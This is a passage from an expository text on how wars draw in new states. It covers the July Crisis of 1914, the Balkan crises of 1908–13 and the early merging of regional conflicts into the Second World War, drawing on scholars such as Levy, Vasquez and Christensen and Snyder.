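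A fair test would also include states that sought gain but stayed out, such as Spain, whose motives resembled Italy's. In June 1940 Spain offered to join Germany in return for territory that included French Morocco. Germany did not accept the terms, and Spain never formally entered the war.

### Whether joiners favor the winning side

Counting the joiners who finished on the winning side would exaggerate any preference for winners, because their help is part of the reason their side won. A better test compares the two sides' strength just before each entry. Ruggiero's estimate that outsiders tend to join the stronger side fits Schweller's argument, but the side that is stronger at the start of a dispute may not be the one winning on the battlefield. A model based only on prewar strength would also ignore when outsiders join, so it could not account for the reversal in the worked example.

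Liebel tries to capture such changes with data on individual battles in interstate wars from 1823 to 1988. He argues that prewar conditions matter less as a war goes on, and that outsiders reconsider whether to join when the fighting moves or when allies enter or leave. His four case studies are China in Korea, France in the Gulf War, Sardinia in the Crimean War and Brazil in the Second World War. All four states first decided to stay out, then joined after conditions changed.

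Liebel counts 95 interstate wars between 1816 and 2007, of which 26 grew beyond the original belligerents. Those 26 lasted 552 days on average, compared with 358 for the rest. Late joiners may account for some of this difference by making a settlement harder to reach, but long wars also give outsiders more time to join. The Austro-Prussian War of 1866 lasted less than seven weeks, leaving France little time to reconsider its neutrality.

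The wars that grew also killed an average of about 1.08 million soldiers each, compared with 59,000 in the others. This difference comes almost entirely from a few wars. Wolford, using the same source for battle deaths, counts 27.1 million in the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam combined. If all four are among Liebel's 26, the other 22 averaged about 39,000 deaths, fewer than the average for the wars that did not grow.

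Joiners can also change who wins. Scott Gartner and Randolph Siverson argued in 1996 that initiators choose targets they expect to receive no help, and found that initiators did worse when the target did receive help. The wars that spread are therefore partly those in which the initiator misjudged who would join, so their results don't show what a joiner would have achieved in an average war.

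## How the Austro-Serbian war of 1914 became a world war

Austria-Hungary meant to fight only Serbia. Within a week of its declaration of war on July 28, 1914, all of Europe's six great powers except Italy were fighting. That week is the standard example of a cascade, in which each entry into a conflict triggers the next. Few of the governments involved had a treaty that obliged them to act as they did, although alliances are the usual explanation for the cascade.

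### From the assassination to the ultimatum

On June 28 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped to arm and train him, apparently without the prime minister's approval. The archduke had opposed a war with Serbia, but many leaders in Vienna already wanted to crush it because it had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 and hoped to absorb the Serbs under Austrian rule.

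Austria-Hungary would not attack Serbia without protection against Russia, which saw itself as the guardian of the Slavs. On July 5 an Austrian envoy asked for support in Berlin. Kaiser Wilhelm II promised it even if Russia intervened, and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, confirmed the promise the next day. This "blank check", as historians call it, went beyond the two countries' 1879 alliance treaty, which obliged Germany to fight if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary. Germany could have insisted on approving the Austrian demands first, or offered support only for a limited strike.

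In the debate *Beginning the Great War* (Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014), William Mulligan argues that Wilhelm and Bethmann preferred a local war and doubted that Russia would fight. Jack Levy agrees that they hoped to confine the war to the Balkans but stresses that they knowingly risked a larger one. He also argues that Austria-Hungary would not have attacked Serbia without Germany's promise of support.

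According to Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, published by 1914-1918-online, ministers in Vienna agreed on July 7 to provoke a war by making demands that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, objected, and he gave way a week later. The ministers then waited to send the demands because many soldiers were on leave for the harvest and the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was about to visit St. Petersburg. They wanted him at sea when the news broke, so that he and the Tsar could not agree on a response in person.

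This delay probably made the war harder to localize. Thomas Otte suggests in the same debate that the other powers would have tolerated a quick occupation of Belgrade followed by limited demands. The Romanian prime minister remarked on July 24 that Austria-Hungary would have had Europe's sympathy if it had acted at once. But its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, wanted to destroy the Serbian army, which required weeks of preparation.

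Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum on the evening of July 23 and gave Serbia forty-eight hours to reply. It demanded that Serbia suppress anti-Austrian publications, dismiss officers whom Vienna accused of hostile propaganda and let Austrian officials take part in an inquiry on Serbian soil. Serbia accepted most of the demands but refused the Austrian role in the inquiry, which might have led to its own head of military intelligence. Some historians think the prospect of Russian help encouraged the refusal. Austria-Hungary had already told its envoy to break off relations whatever the answer, and it declared war on July 28.

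### Russia mobilizes

Russia had no treaty obliging it to defend Serbia, but its ministers feared that another retreat would end Russian influence in the Balkans just as Ottoman power there was collapsing. On July 24 they agreed to advise Serbia not to resist an invasion, to ask Vienna for more time, and to seek the Tsar's permission to mobilize part of the army. On July 26 Russia began a "period preparatory to war", a set of secret measures short of mobilization. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped that the threat of force would make Austria-Hungary accept mediation. German leaders interpreted these measures as an early mobilization.

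To mobilize, an army called up its reservists, formed them into units and sent them to the frontier by rail on a fixed timetable. Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister, wanted to mobilize only the four military districts meant for use against Austria-Hungary, so as not to threaten Germany. The generals objected that they had no workable plan for this and that a partial mobilization would disrupt a general one if Germany entered the war. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization on July 29, but that evening, after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm, he ordered a partial one instead. His ministers and generals persuaded him to order general mobilization the next afternoon, and it began on July 31.

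The timetables made partial mobilization disruptive, but a ruler could still interrupt them, as the Tsar did when he withdrew his first order. Russia could also mobilize fully without attacking, because its army could wait behind the border for weeks. Germany could not wait like this because its plan depended on beating France before Russia was ready.

### Why Austria-Hungary did not halt in Belgrade

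Wilhelm read the Serbian reply on the morning of July 28 and concluded that no reason for war remained. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, which lay just across the border, and hold it until Serbia had carried out its promises. Bethmann sent the idea to Vienna only that night, after Austria-Hungary had declared war, and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to restrain its ally. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, made a similar proposal on July 29.

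That evening Bethmann learned from his ambassador in London that Britain would probably enter a war between Germany and France. He urged Vienna to accept the halt and at one point threatened to abandon Austria-Hungary. Levy argues that this failed because Austria-Hungary had already committed itself by declaring war, Russia was moving toward general mobilization, and the chief of the German General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was urging the Austrians on. Vienna therefore received opposite advice from Germany's civilian and military leaders within the same day.

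The proposal also did not suit the Austrian army. Conrad could not invade before about August 12, so he had no force ready to take Belgrade and stop there while the diplomats talked. The Serbian government had already left the city, and holding it would not have destroyed the Serbian army. For Russia, a halt raised the commitment problem described earlier in the bargaining model. Once Austrian troops were in Belgrade, Vienna could raise its demands, and Russia could do little to oppose them if it had already stood its army down.

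### Germany's war plan

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Under the Schlieffen Plan, its army would march through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then move east against Russia, which would mobilize more slowly. A war that began in the Balkans therefore led Germany to attack Belgium and France. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, point out that an earlier chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, had preferred a limited attack on Russia and a defensive line against France. Under that approach, the war might have stayed in the east if the French had hesitated to attack strong German positions.

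Suppose that a world war required seven successive decisions: Germany backed Austria-Hungary, Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, Russia mobilized, Germany went to war with Russia, Germany attacked France, Germany invaded Belgium, and Britain joined. If each had an 80 percent chance once the previous one had been made, all seven would have had a 21 percent chance. But under Germany's war plan, the attack on France and the invasion of Belgium followed almost automatically from war with Russia. If those two are treated as certain, the chance rises to 33 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how a plan can make a war more likely to spread even if no government becomes more willing to fight.

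On July 31 Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilizing, and declared war on August 1. A misleading report that Britain might stay neutral then led Wilhelm to tell Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that he could not improvise such a deployment. The General Staff had no current plan for an eastern campaign because it had chosen in 1913 to stop updating the old one.

### France and Belgium

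In its 1894 alliance with Russia, France had promised to fight Germany if Germany attacked Russia. Poincaré had repeated France's support in St. Petersburg, and according to Mombauer, the allies did not discuss which Austrian demands on Serbia they might accept. Christensen and Snyder trace this firmness to the Moroccan crisis of 1911, when Russia gave France little help against Germany. French leaders came to fear facing Germany alone more than being dragged into a Balkan war.

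By the end of July France mainly wanted Britain to see Germany as the aggressor, so it kept its troops ten kilometers behind the frontier and put off full mobilization. On July 31 Germany asked whether France would stay neutral in a Russo-German war. A promise of neutrality would probably not have been enough, because the German ambassador had orders to demand the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as security. France replied that it would act according to its interests, and Germany declared war on August 3.

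Belgium had no ally in the war and no quarrel with Germany. On August 2 Germany demanded free passage for its army and gave Belgium twelve hours to decide. It promised to leave after the war and pay for any damage. Belgium could have let the Germans through under protest, but it refused, and German troops crossed the border on August 4.

### Britain decides

Britain had settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904, and the two general staffs had held talks since then, but no treaty obliged it to fight for France. Most of the cabinet did not want a war over Serbia, so Grey could not promise France support or threaten Germany on the cabinet's behalf. He feared that a promise would make France and Russia less careful. Mombauer notes that British leaders also feared the peace that would follow if they stayed out, whether Germany or Russia won.

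On August 2 the British cabinet agreed to protect the French coast from the German fleet. Germany's invasion of Belgium, whose neutrality Britain and other powers had guaranteed in 1839, then gave most of the doubtful ministers a reason for war that the public would accept. Britain demanded that Germany withdraw, and went to war when its ultimatum ran out on the night of August 4.

Whether an earlier British warning would have stopped Germany depends on what German leaders expected Britain to do. Levy thinks, though he is not certain, that Chancellor Bethmann and Kaiser Wilhelm knew Britain would not let Germany crush France, but hoped it would act too late to affect the opening campaign. Otte cites a conversation Bethmann had shortly before the assassination as evidence that he already expected Britain to enter a war in which Germany attacked France or Belgium.

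### Which entries were treaty obligations

The following table compares what each state had promised with what it did.

| State | Relevant commitment | Duty to fight in August 1914 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1879 alliance with Austria-Hungary | Only if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary | Declared war on Russia, August 1 |
| Russia | No defense treaty with Serbia | None toward Serbia | Mobilized on Serbia's behalf |
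| France | 1894 alliance with Russia | Yes, once Germany attacked Russia | Refused to promise neutrality |
| Britain | Understandings with France; 1839 guarantee of Belgium | None toward France; disputed for Belgium | Declared war on Germany, August 4 |
| Italy | 1882 alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary | Only if its allies were victims of an unprovoked attack | Stayed neutral |
| Romania | Secret 1883 alliance with Austria-Hungary | Only if another state attacked its ally | Stayed neutral |

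France's duty to Russia is the only one in the table that clearly applied. Germany declared war on Russia although Russia had not attacked Austria-Hungary, which did not itself declare war on Russia until August 6. Italy's allies had kept their plans from it, and its treaty gave it good grounds for neutrality. A count that ignored treaty terms, like Siverson and King's, would still classify Germany as having kept its promise and Italy as having broken one.

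Alliances still affected the crisis because governments expected their allies to support them. German backing made Austria-Hungary bolder, and French backing did the same for Russia. Levy quotes the historian Samuel Williamson's view that there were several blank checks in 1914, including one from France to Russia and another from both of them to Serbia. Otte, who in *July Crisis* (2014) denies that the alliance system was decisive for much of the crisis, thinks Germany's promise of support removed the main benefit of its alliance with Austria-Hungary, which was that Germany could restrain its ally by withholding that support.

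### Vasquez's six processes and the later waves

Vasquez examined each pair of states that went to war and sorted the reasons into his six processes of contagion:

- **Alliances.** One version begins when a state uses its ally's backing to coerce a rival and the rival refuses to yield, as Russia did in July 1914. In the other, which Vasquez calls "valence balancing", a state already at war adds its allies' enemies to its own. Austria-Hungary declared war on Belgium on August 28, for example, though it had no dispute with it.
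- **Contiguity.** A shared border brings the fighting within reach.
- **Territorial rivalry.** A state enters against a neighbor whose land it claims, as Italy did in 1915.
- **Opportunity.** The war weakens a rival or breaks down the political order that had kept a state in check. Japan's attack on German possessions in Asia is a plausible example.
- **Economic dependence.** Trade or finance ties a neutral state to one of the belligerents.
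- **Brute force.** A stronger state forces a neutral one into the war, as Germany did to Belgium. Britain and France put similar pressure on Greece before it entered in 1917.

The declarations of war that Vasquez lists came in three waves, with gaps of more than six months between them. Eight states joined Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1914. Four followed in 1915 and 1916 (Italy, Bulgaria, Portugal and Romania), and five in 1917 (the United States, Greece, Siam, China and Brazil). Counting pairs of opponents makes the later waves look larger, because a newcomer may face many enemies at once. Bulgaria's entry added six pairs within a week.

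Most of the countries that joined in August 1914 decided within days and under threat of attack, while those that joined in 1915 and 1916 had time to watch the battlefield and bargain over the spoils. Only the first wave was a cascade in the strict sense. A single explanation of why the war grew would have to account for both waves.

Vasquez presents his conclusions as hypotheses because he drew them from one war, and other wars would have to confirm them. As a first check, he asks whether the states that stayed neutral lacked the features that brought others in. A feature shared by every state that joined explains little if it was equally common among the neutrals.

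In a short review, Wolford praises the study's detail but thinks Vasquez's "steps to war" theory focuses too little on the growth of Serbian power, which gave Austria-Hungary a reason to fight before Serbia became stronger still. The theory concentrates instead on territorial disputes, rivalries, alliances and arms races.

Vasquez and Wolford also disagree about Belgium. Vasquez argues that Belgium's decision to resist contradicts the bargaining model, because it chose a hopeless war over an offer of restitution. Wolford answers that Belgium had good reason not to believe the offer, since Germany could have broken its promise once its army controlled the country. Wolford's reply seems stronger, because the model itself describes this kind of commitment problem.

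Wolford also finds that very similar causes brought the first and last states into the war, which supports the bargaining theorists' view that joining a war is a second breakdown of peace.

### The United States in 1917

The United States' connection to the war was economic. It had no alliance with any belligerent, no border near the fighting and no claim to territory in Europe. Britain's blockade had cut off most American trade with Germany, while American firms sold food and munitions to Britain and France, and American investors had lent the Allies more than two billion dollars by early 1917.

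These ties exposed the United States to German attack but did not by themselves bring it into the war. A German submarine killed 128 Americans when it sank the British liner *Lusitania* in May 1915. President Woodrow Wilson protested but kept the country neutral, and Germany restricted its submarines after another crisis in 1916. In January 1917, German leaders decided to sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. They expected this to bring the United States into the war, but the navy had assured them that Britain would have to seek peace within about five months, before an American army could reach France.

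Germany also tried to recruit Mexico. It offered an alliance if the United States entered the war, with support for recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British intelligence intercepted the telegram, and American newspapers published it on March 1. After German submarines sank several American ships that month, Congress declared war on Germany on April 6.

German leaders largely foresaw how the United States would respond and went ahead anyway, whereas the usual fear about wars that spread is that leaders fail to foresee who will join. Their mistake was to underestimate how long Britain could last. The United States declared war on Austria-Hungary only in December 1917 and never on Bulgaria or the Ottoman Empire, so valence balancing did not bring it into war with all of Germany's allies.

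### What drove the chain

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, attributed the spread of the war in 1914 to the balance among the great powers. He argued that when several states are about equally strong, each depends on its allies for safety and must follow even a reckless one into war. Christensen and Snyder questioned this explanation because Europe also had several great powers in the 1930s, yet Britain, France and the Soviet Union each tried to leave stopping Germany to the others.

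They explain the contrast by what leaders believed about attack and defense. In 1914 most leaders expected quick offensives to succeed, so an ally left alone might lose before help arrived. In the 1930s, with the trench warfare of the First World War behind them, leaders thought they could safely let others fight first. Stephen Van Evera, in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, adds that the 1914 belief in quick offensives also made it valuable to mobilize first and dangerous to wait. That belief was mistaken, since machine guns and railways favored the defender.

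The German war plan is the best evidence for this account. Russia's hurried and disastrous offensive into East Prussia in August 1914, meant to draw German troops away from France, also supports it. The comparison with the 1930s is weaker evidence, because a theory that adds a factor to explain the difference between two cases will almost always fit both.

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, objects that the First World War did not begin in this way. Christensen and Snyder reply in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they were explaining why the war spread across the continent, not why it broke out. Tierney's objection therefore leaves much of their argument intact, but Germany's promise of July still fits it poorly. Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia weeks before any Austrian army was in danger, rather than being dragged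 along by its ally.

In books that reopened the question of war guilt in the 1960s, the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had deliberately sought a war. The political scientist Dale Copeland gives a related explanation based on fear of decline. Russia planned to enlarge its army by 40 percent by 1917, and German leaders doubted that they could win a two-front war after that. Moltke had been calling for war "the sooner the better" since at least 1912.

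Bethmann's pressure on Austria-Hungary to halt at the end of July is harder to fit into this account. He had no reason to apply it if he wanted a European war, unless, as Copeland argues, he meant his appeals to put the blame on Russia. Mulligan adds that a preventive war required Russia to fight, but several German leaders expected it to back down. Otte finds no sign that Germany had coordinated a war plan with Austria-Hungary.

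Levy's account may reconcile some of this evidence. In his account, Bethmann most preferred a local war, then a continental war without Britain, then a peace that favored Austria-Hungary, and lastly a world war. This ranking would explain why he encouraged Austria-Hungary while he expected Britain to stay out, and reversed course on July 29 and 30 when he learned that it would not. If Levy is right, Germany bears a great deal of responsibility, but it need not have planned the war that followed.

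Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility more widely, describing leaders in every capital who misread one another and did not grasp what they were risking. Much in the crisis supports him. Germany misjudged Britain, Russia thought it could threaten Austria-Hungary without alarming Germany, and the French ambassador in St. Petersburg kept important news of Russian mobilization from his government. Otte likewise emphasizes the miscalculations of small circles of advisers, and rejects the idea that railway timetables or arms races left them no choice.

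Shared misjudgment does not make the governments equally responsible. Mombauer points out that Vienna and Berlin created the crisis and ruled out a diplomatic success in advance, while the other governments were responding to it. Misjudgment also explains little about the blank check, since Wilhelm was openly discussing a war with Russia when he gave it. It better explains why nobody stopped in the last days of July, and the belief in attack best explains why the war then moved west so quickly.

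The dispute is hard to settle partly because much of the German record is missing. Bethmann's close aide Kurt Riezler kept diaries from 1911 to 1914, but John Röhl, the fourth participant in the 2014 debate, reports that they were destroyed, probably as late as the 1950s or early 1960s. The published entries for July 1914 are a version Riezler wrote later. Bethmann's own papers have disappeared entirely.

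## Why the Balkan crises of 1908 to 1913 did not become general wars

Many of the conditions that historians blame for the war of 1914 had existed for years, yet Europe's great powers had not fought one another since 1871. Mulligan, in *First World War*, asks why a general war did not come much sooner if the international system was so militarized. Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, ask why the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13 did not lead to a war between great powers, although they arose under similar conditions. Between 1912 and 1914 the main alliances, the military balance among the great powers and most of the leaders stayed much the same. Causes that were present in every crisis can't by themselves explain why only the crisis of 1914 led to a general war.

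The crises of 1905 and 1911 were disputes between France and Germany over Morocco. The Balkan crises of 1908 to 1913 are more comparable to the crisis of 1914 because they began where Austria-Hungary and Russia competed for influence as the Ottoman Empire lost its European provinces.

### Bosnia, 1908–09

Austria-Hungary had governed the Ottoman provinces of Bosnia and Herzegovina since 1878, and in October 1908 it annexed them. The Russian foreign minister, Alexander Izvolsky, had privately agreed to this in return for Austrian help in opening the Turkish Straits to Russian warships. Vienna announced the annexation before he had won the other powers' consent to opening the Straits, and he gained nothing. Serbia, which hoped to acquire Bosnia itself, called up reservists and demanded compensation.

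Russia could not back Serbia with force. Its army had not recovered from defeat by Japan in 1905, and the war minister told his colleagues that it was unfit to fight. France told Russia that it did not consider Bosnia worth a war. In March 1909 Germany demanded a yes or no on whether Russia would recognize Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and Russia gave way. Serbia did the same at the end of the month, promising to reduce its army and live with Austria-Hungary as a good neighbor.

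Peace had depended on Russia's weakness, which Russia was working to overcome. Russian diplomats also helped Serbia and Bulgaria form an alliance in March 1912, hoping it would block further Austrian expansion. Greece and Montenegro joined through separate agreements, and in October the four states attacked the Ottoman Empire instead.

### The mobilizations of 1912 and the London conference

By the end of November 1912 Serbian troops had reached the Adriatic coast at Durazzo, now Durrës in Albania. Austria-Hungary refused to let Serbia keep a port there, partly because the Russian navy might use it, and called for an Albanian state instead. Russia retained several hundred thousand conscripts who were due to go home that autumn. Austria-Hungary called up reservists and reinforced Galicia, its province on the Russian border.

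In late November the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, persuaded the Tsar to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone. Vladimir Kokovtsov, who chaired the Council of Ministers, objected that Germany would stand by its ally and Russia would have to fight both. He suggested instead keeping the conscripts in service for another six months, and the Tsar agreed. The abandoned plan closely resembled the partial mobilization that Russia attempted in July 1914, five months after the Tsar had dismissed Kokovtsov.

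Grey, the British foreign secretary, brought the ambassadors of the other five great powers together in London from December 17. They quickly agreed that Albania would be self-governing and that Serbia would have commercial access to the sea but no port of its own. Russia did not insist on Serbia's claim. Albania's borders were harder to settle. Austria-Hungary let Serbia have the inland town of Djakova, and Russia in return accepted that Scutari, in the north, would go to Albania.

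The conference worked partly because Britain and Germany both wanted a settlement and put pressure on their partners. The German chancellor, Bethmann, had publicly promised to defend Austria-Hungary, but in February 1913 he privately warned Vienna that using force would be a grave mistake while Britain might still be drawing away from France and Russia. A month later Austria-Hungary reduced its forces in Galicia and Russia released its conscripts. When Grey proposed another conference of ambassadors on July 26, 1914, Germany declined.

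### Three more crises in 1913

After the great powers assigned Scutari to Albania, Montenegro kept besieging the town with Serbian help. In April 1913 five of the powers sent warships to blockade the Montenegrin coast. Russia sent none but did not object. The Serbian troops withdrew, but the town still fell to Montenegro later that month. Austria-Hungary then prepared to attack on its own, and the Montenegrin king gave up Scutari in early May before any attack began.

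The Second Balkan War began at the end of June, when Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece over the division of Macedonia. Bulgaria had sent most of its army to that front and left its other borders almost undefended. Romania invaded from the north on July 10. Within two weeks, the Ottomans retook Adrianople, which they had lost to Bulgaria that spring. In peace treaties that August and September, Bulgaria lost land to all four countries.

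Two more states joined the Second Balkan War within a month, but no great power did. Austria-Hungary considered helping Bulgaria in order to stop Serbia from growing, but Germany and Italy would not support it. Russia had no wish to rescue Bulgaria, which had gone to war rather than wait for the Tsar to arbitrate. The war also ended within six weeks, so the powers had little time to change their minds.

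In autumn 1913, Serbian troops, fighting an Albanian uprising, occupied territory that the London conference had given to Albania. On October 18 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to leave. Wilhelm II strongly approved, Russia advised Serbia to comply, and Serbia withdrew. Many officials in Vienna concluded that an ultimatum with German support achieved more than months of joint diplomacy.

### What had changed by the summer of 1914

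Levy and Mulligan argue that by 1914 power and alliances had shifted much more in the Balkans than among the great powers, and that these local shifts affected the great powers' own security. The Balkan Wars had increased Serbia's population by about half. Bulgaria's defeat had turned it away from Russia and left Serbia as Russia's main partner in the region, so abandoning Serbia would have harmed Russia more in 1914 than in 1909. Romania, Austria-Hungary's secret ally, was moving toward Russia. The Austrian army had counted on Romanian troops to help against Russia, and now had to consider that they might fight on the other side.

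Reputation also connected the crises. Russia had backed down in 1909, in 1912 over the Serbian port, and again in October 1913. Its ministers feared that if it did so again, neither friends nor enemies would believe them. Austria-Hungary had paid for a long mobilization in 1912–13, yet Serbia had still grown stronger. The way each crisis ended therefore preserved peace at the time but made the next one harder to settle.

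The political scientist Jonathan Mercer disputes part of this reasoning. In a 1996 book on the crises before the First World War, he argues that governments usually attribute an opponent's retreat to its circumstances, not its character, and so don't expect it to retreat again. German leaders who thought Russia would back down in 1914 pointed to its unfinished rearmament, which fits his view. But leaders who believe their reputation is at stake may fight to protect it even if they are wrong about how others see them.

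Levy and Mulligan argue that the assassination of Franz Ferdinand was more than a pretext, because it removed the most powerful advocate of peace in Vienna. As heir, he had his own military staff, and he was on good terms with Wilhelm. He wanted to reform the empire before it fought anyone, and he feared that a war with Russia would bring down both monarchies. Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, proposed war with Serbia twenty-five times in 1913 alone, by the historian Hew Strachan's count, and Franz Ferdinand was his most important opponent. When Conrad proposed it again after the assassination, nobody of Franz Ferdinand's standing opposed him.

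Franz Ferdinand was less consistent than this summary suggests. He helped bring Conrad back as chief of staff in December 1912 and briefly favored force against Serbia himself. He was also alive in October 1913, when Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum that could have led to war if refused. The table below compares what the other governments did in each crisis.

| Crisis | Germany | Russia | Serbia or Montenegro |
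|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia, 1908–09 | Backed Austria-Hungary firmly | Gave way | Serbia gave way |
| Serbian port, 1912–13 | Promised support, urged restraint | Kept conscripts but did not mobilize | Serbia gave up the port |
| Scutari, spring 1913 | Joined the blockade | Accepted the powers' decision | Montenegro gave up the town |
| Albanian border, October 1913 | Backed Austria-Hungary firmly | Advised Serbia to comply | Serbia withdrew |
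| July 1914 | Urged quick action | Mobilized | Serbia refused one main demand |

The crisis of October 1913 is the most useful comparison, because it came only nine months before July 1914. By then Serbia had made its gains, Bulgaria had been defeated and Germany supported an ultimatum. The changes in the Balkans therefore can't explain why only the 1914 crisis led to a general war, though they may have made both crises more dangerous than the one in 1909.

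In 1913 Austria-Hungary wanted Serbian troops out of Albania, and Serbia could satisfy it by withdrawing them. In 1914 it wanted Serbia to reject its demands. Franz Ferdinand's absence and anger at his murder both help to explain this choice. Since the assassination caused both, comparing the two crises alone can't separate their effects.

### Whether another spark would have served

Scholars disagree about whether Europe in 1914 was a powder keg that almost any spark could have set off. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) collects several sides of this debate. William Thompson argues that several rivalries had become tense and entangled by 1914, so another incident could have started the war if the assassination had failed. Paul Schroeder calls the war unavoidable because the great powers had given up the restraint that once kept their disputes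 manageable. Richard Ned Lebow answers that war needed an unusual coincidence of changes in Vienna, Berlin and St. Petersburg, and that the assassination was one of its causes.

The powder-keg view offers a simple answer to why war came in 1914 and not before. If each of the five crises from 1905 to 1914, counting 1912–13 as one, had a 20 percent chance of causing a general war, the chance of at least one such war by the end of the fifth would have been 67 percent. War would then have been likely even if nothing important had changed between crises, and its arrival in 1914 would need no special explanation.

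The risks changed from one crisis to the next, which counts against the simplest form of this reply. Russia was far better prepared to fight in 1914 than in 1909, and Germany gave Austria-Hungary different advice in July 1914 than in February 1913. A defender of the powder-keg view can still answer that such changes were making war more likely with every crisis.

We can test the claim about Franz Ferdinand by imagining a similar provocation that left him alive. Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, was riding in the same car. If Princip had killed only Potiorek, Austria-Hungary would still have had a murdered official and evidence of Serbian involvement, but the heir to the throne would have taken part in the discussions that followed. Levy and Mulligan conclude that a crisis with Franz Ferdinand present would probably have ended differently.

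This seems plausible for the summer of 1914. Austria-Hungary could not go to war without the Emperor's consent, and Franz Joseph was eighty-three and had refused Conrad's proposals before. Wilhelm might also have been slower to promise support without a murdered friend to avenge. But a governor's murder would still have angered Vienna, and because the archduke changed his mind in December 1912, nobody can be sure what he would have advised.

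Thompson's argument covers a longer period, so he could accept all this and still expect a general war by around 1917. Their disagreement would then be about whether the danger would have grown or faded after 1914. Russia's larger army might have deterred Germany and Austria-Hungary, or they might have decided to attack before it was ready. Franz Joseph died in November 1916, so a surviving Franz Ferdinand would by then have been Emperor, with much more power to prevent a war. The powder-keg view is therefore more convincing as a claim that Europe was dangerous than as a claim that any one crisis was as likely as another to start a general war.

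### How closely connected Europe had become

Vasquez, Diehl and colleagues (2011) tested the structural side of this debate in *The ConflictSpace of Cataclysm* by measuring the ties between states. Their study came out of ConflictSpace, a University of Illinois project. According to the university's News Bureau, the project combined geographical analysis with social network analysis and took the First World War as its first case.

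The density of a network is the number of ties it contains divided by the number it could contain. The six great powers of Europe formed fifteen pairs. The same four pairs had defensive alliances in 1900 and in 1913, a density of 27 percent. Adding Britain's understandings with France (1904) and Russia (1907) raises the 1913 figure to 40 percent. Whether Europe's alliances became denser therefore depends partly on whether the count includes looser agreements and smaller states.

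Vasquez and colleagues measured the density of alliances, rivalries between states and territorial disputes. All three became denser between 1900 and the end of 1913, though by different amounts. They conclude that the structure of the international system made a war more likely to spread in 1914 than earlier in the century. In their account, shared borders combined with these ties to turn the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a world war.

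The density of ties between states and the loss of Franz Ferdinand may both have mattered, because they affected different steps. He could influence whether Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, while the ties affected who would join the war after an attack. In the invented example from the previous section, five uncertain decisions with an 80 percent chance each gave a 33 percent chance of a world war. If Franz Ferdinand had been alive and his presence had cut the chance of an Austrian attack from 80 to 30 percent, the chance of a world war would have fallen to about 12 percent. If he had still been dead, but weaker ties had cut the last three chances (Russia mobilizing, Germany fighting Russia, and Britain joining) to 50 percent each, it would have fallen to about 8 percent.

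Nobody can estimate the real probabilities from a single world war. A rise in density before one war is consistent with the theory, but many other things increased in Europe between 1900 and 1913, including military spending. A stronger test would compare wars over many years to see whether those that began when density was high drew in more states. The crises of 1913 do rule out the claim that dense ties were enough to spread a war, because the great powers stayed out of the Second Balkan War even though the network was close to its densest.

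## How separate regional wars merged into the Second World War

The Second World War grew out of several regional conflicts, whereas the First spread from one fight between two states. In *The Next Global War*, Brands (2024) describes three regional crises with separate causes: Japan's expansion in China and the Pacific, Italy's bid for an empire in Africa and the Mediterranean, and Germany's attempt to dominate Europe. Through the late 1930s, the three governments were rivals about as often as allies.

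### How two wars become one

Wars merge when two conflicts already under way become one, which is different from a new party joining someone else's war. Suppose A is fighting B, while C is fighting D in another region over something else. The two wars may merge if A and C acquire a shared enemy, for instance because A attacks D as well, or if they sign a pact to fight together. They may also merge if both depend on the same resource, such as a navy that D needs in two oceans at once.

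A shared resource can affect a conflict without adding a party to it. In 1938 Britain dealt cautiously with Hitler over Austria and Czechoslovakia, partly because Japan threatened its Asian colonies and Italy its Mediterranean sea routes. A new shared enemy, by contrast, changes who is fighting whom. If A is at war with B, and C is separately at war with D, there are two pairs of opponents. If the wars merge completely, A and C are each at war with both B and D, which makes four pairs. A and C then depend on each other, because if either were defeated, enemy forces would be free to attack the other.

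A data set can make the merger of two wars look like a country joining an existing war. The Correlates of War Project ends the Sino-Japanese war of 1937 in December 1941 and counts China as a participant in the Second World War from then on, although China was still fighting Japan on the same ground.

### From China to the fall of France

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and began a full-scale war against China in July 1937. The sides that would fight the Second World War were not yet clear. China's main arms suppliers were the Soviet Union and, until 1938, Germany, according to Zelikow's *Confronting Another Axis?* (2024).

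Soviet and Japanese troops fought on the border of Manchuria in 1938, and much more heavily on the Mongolian border from May to September 1939. That August, while Soviet forces were surrounding the Japanese there, Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union without consulting Japan, whose prime minister resigned within a week. Japan agreed to a ceasefire in mid-September, and the Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland two days later.

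Japan and Italy both stayed neutral when Germany attacked Poland on September 1. For the next nine months, no country fought in both the war in China and the war between Germany and the western Allies.

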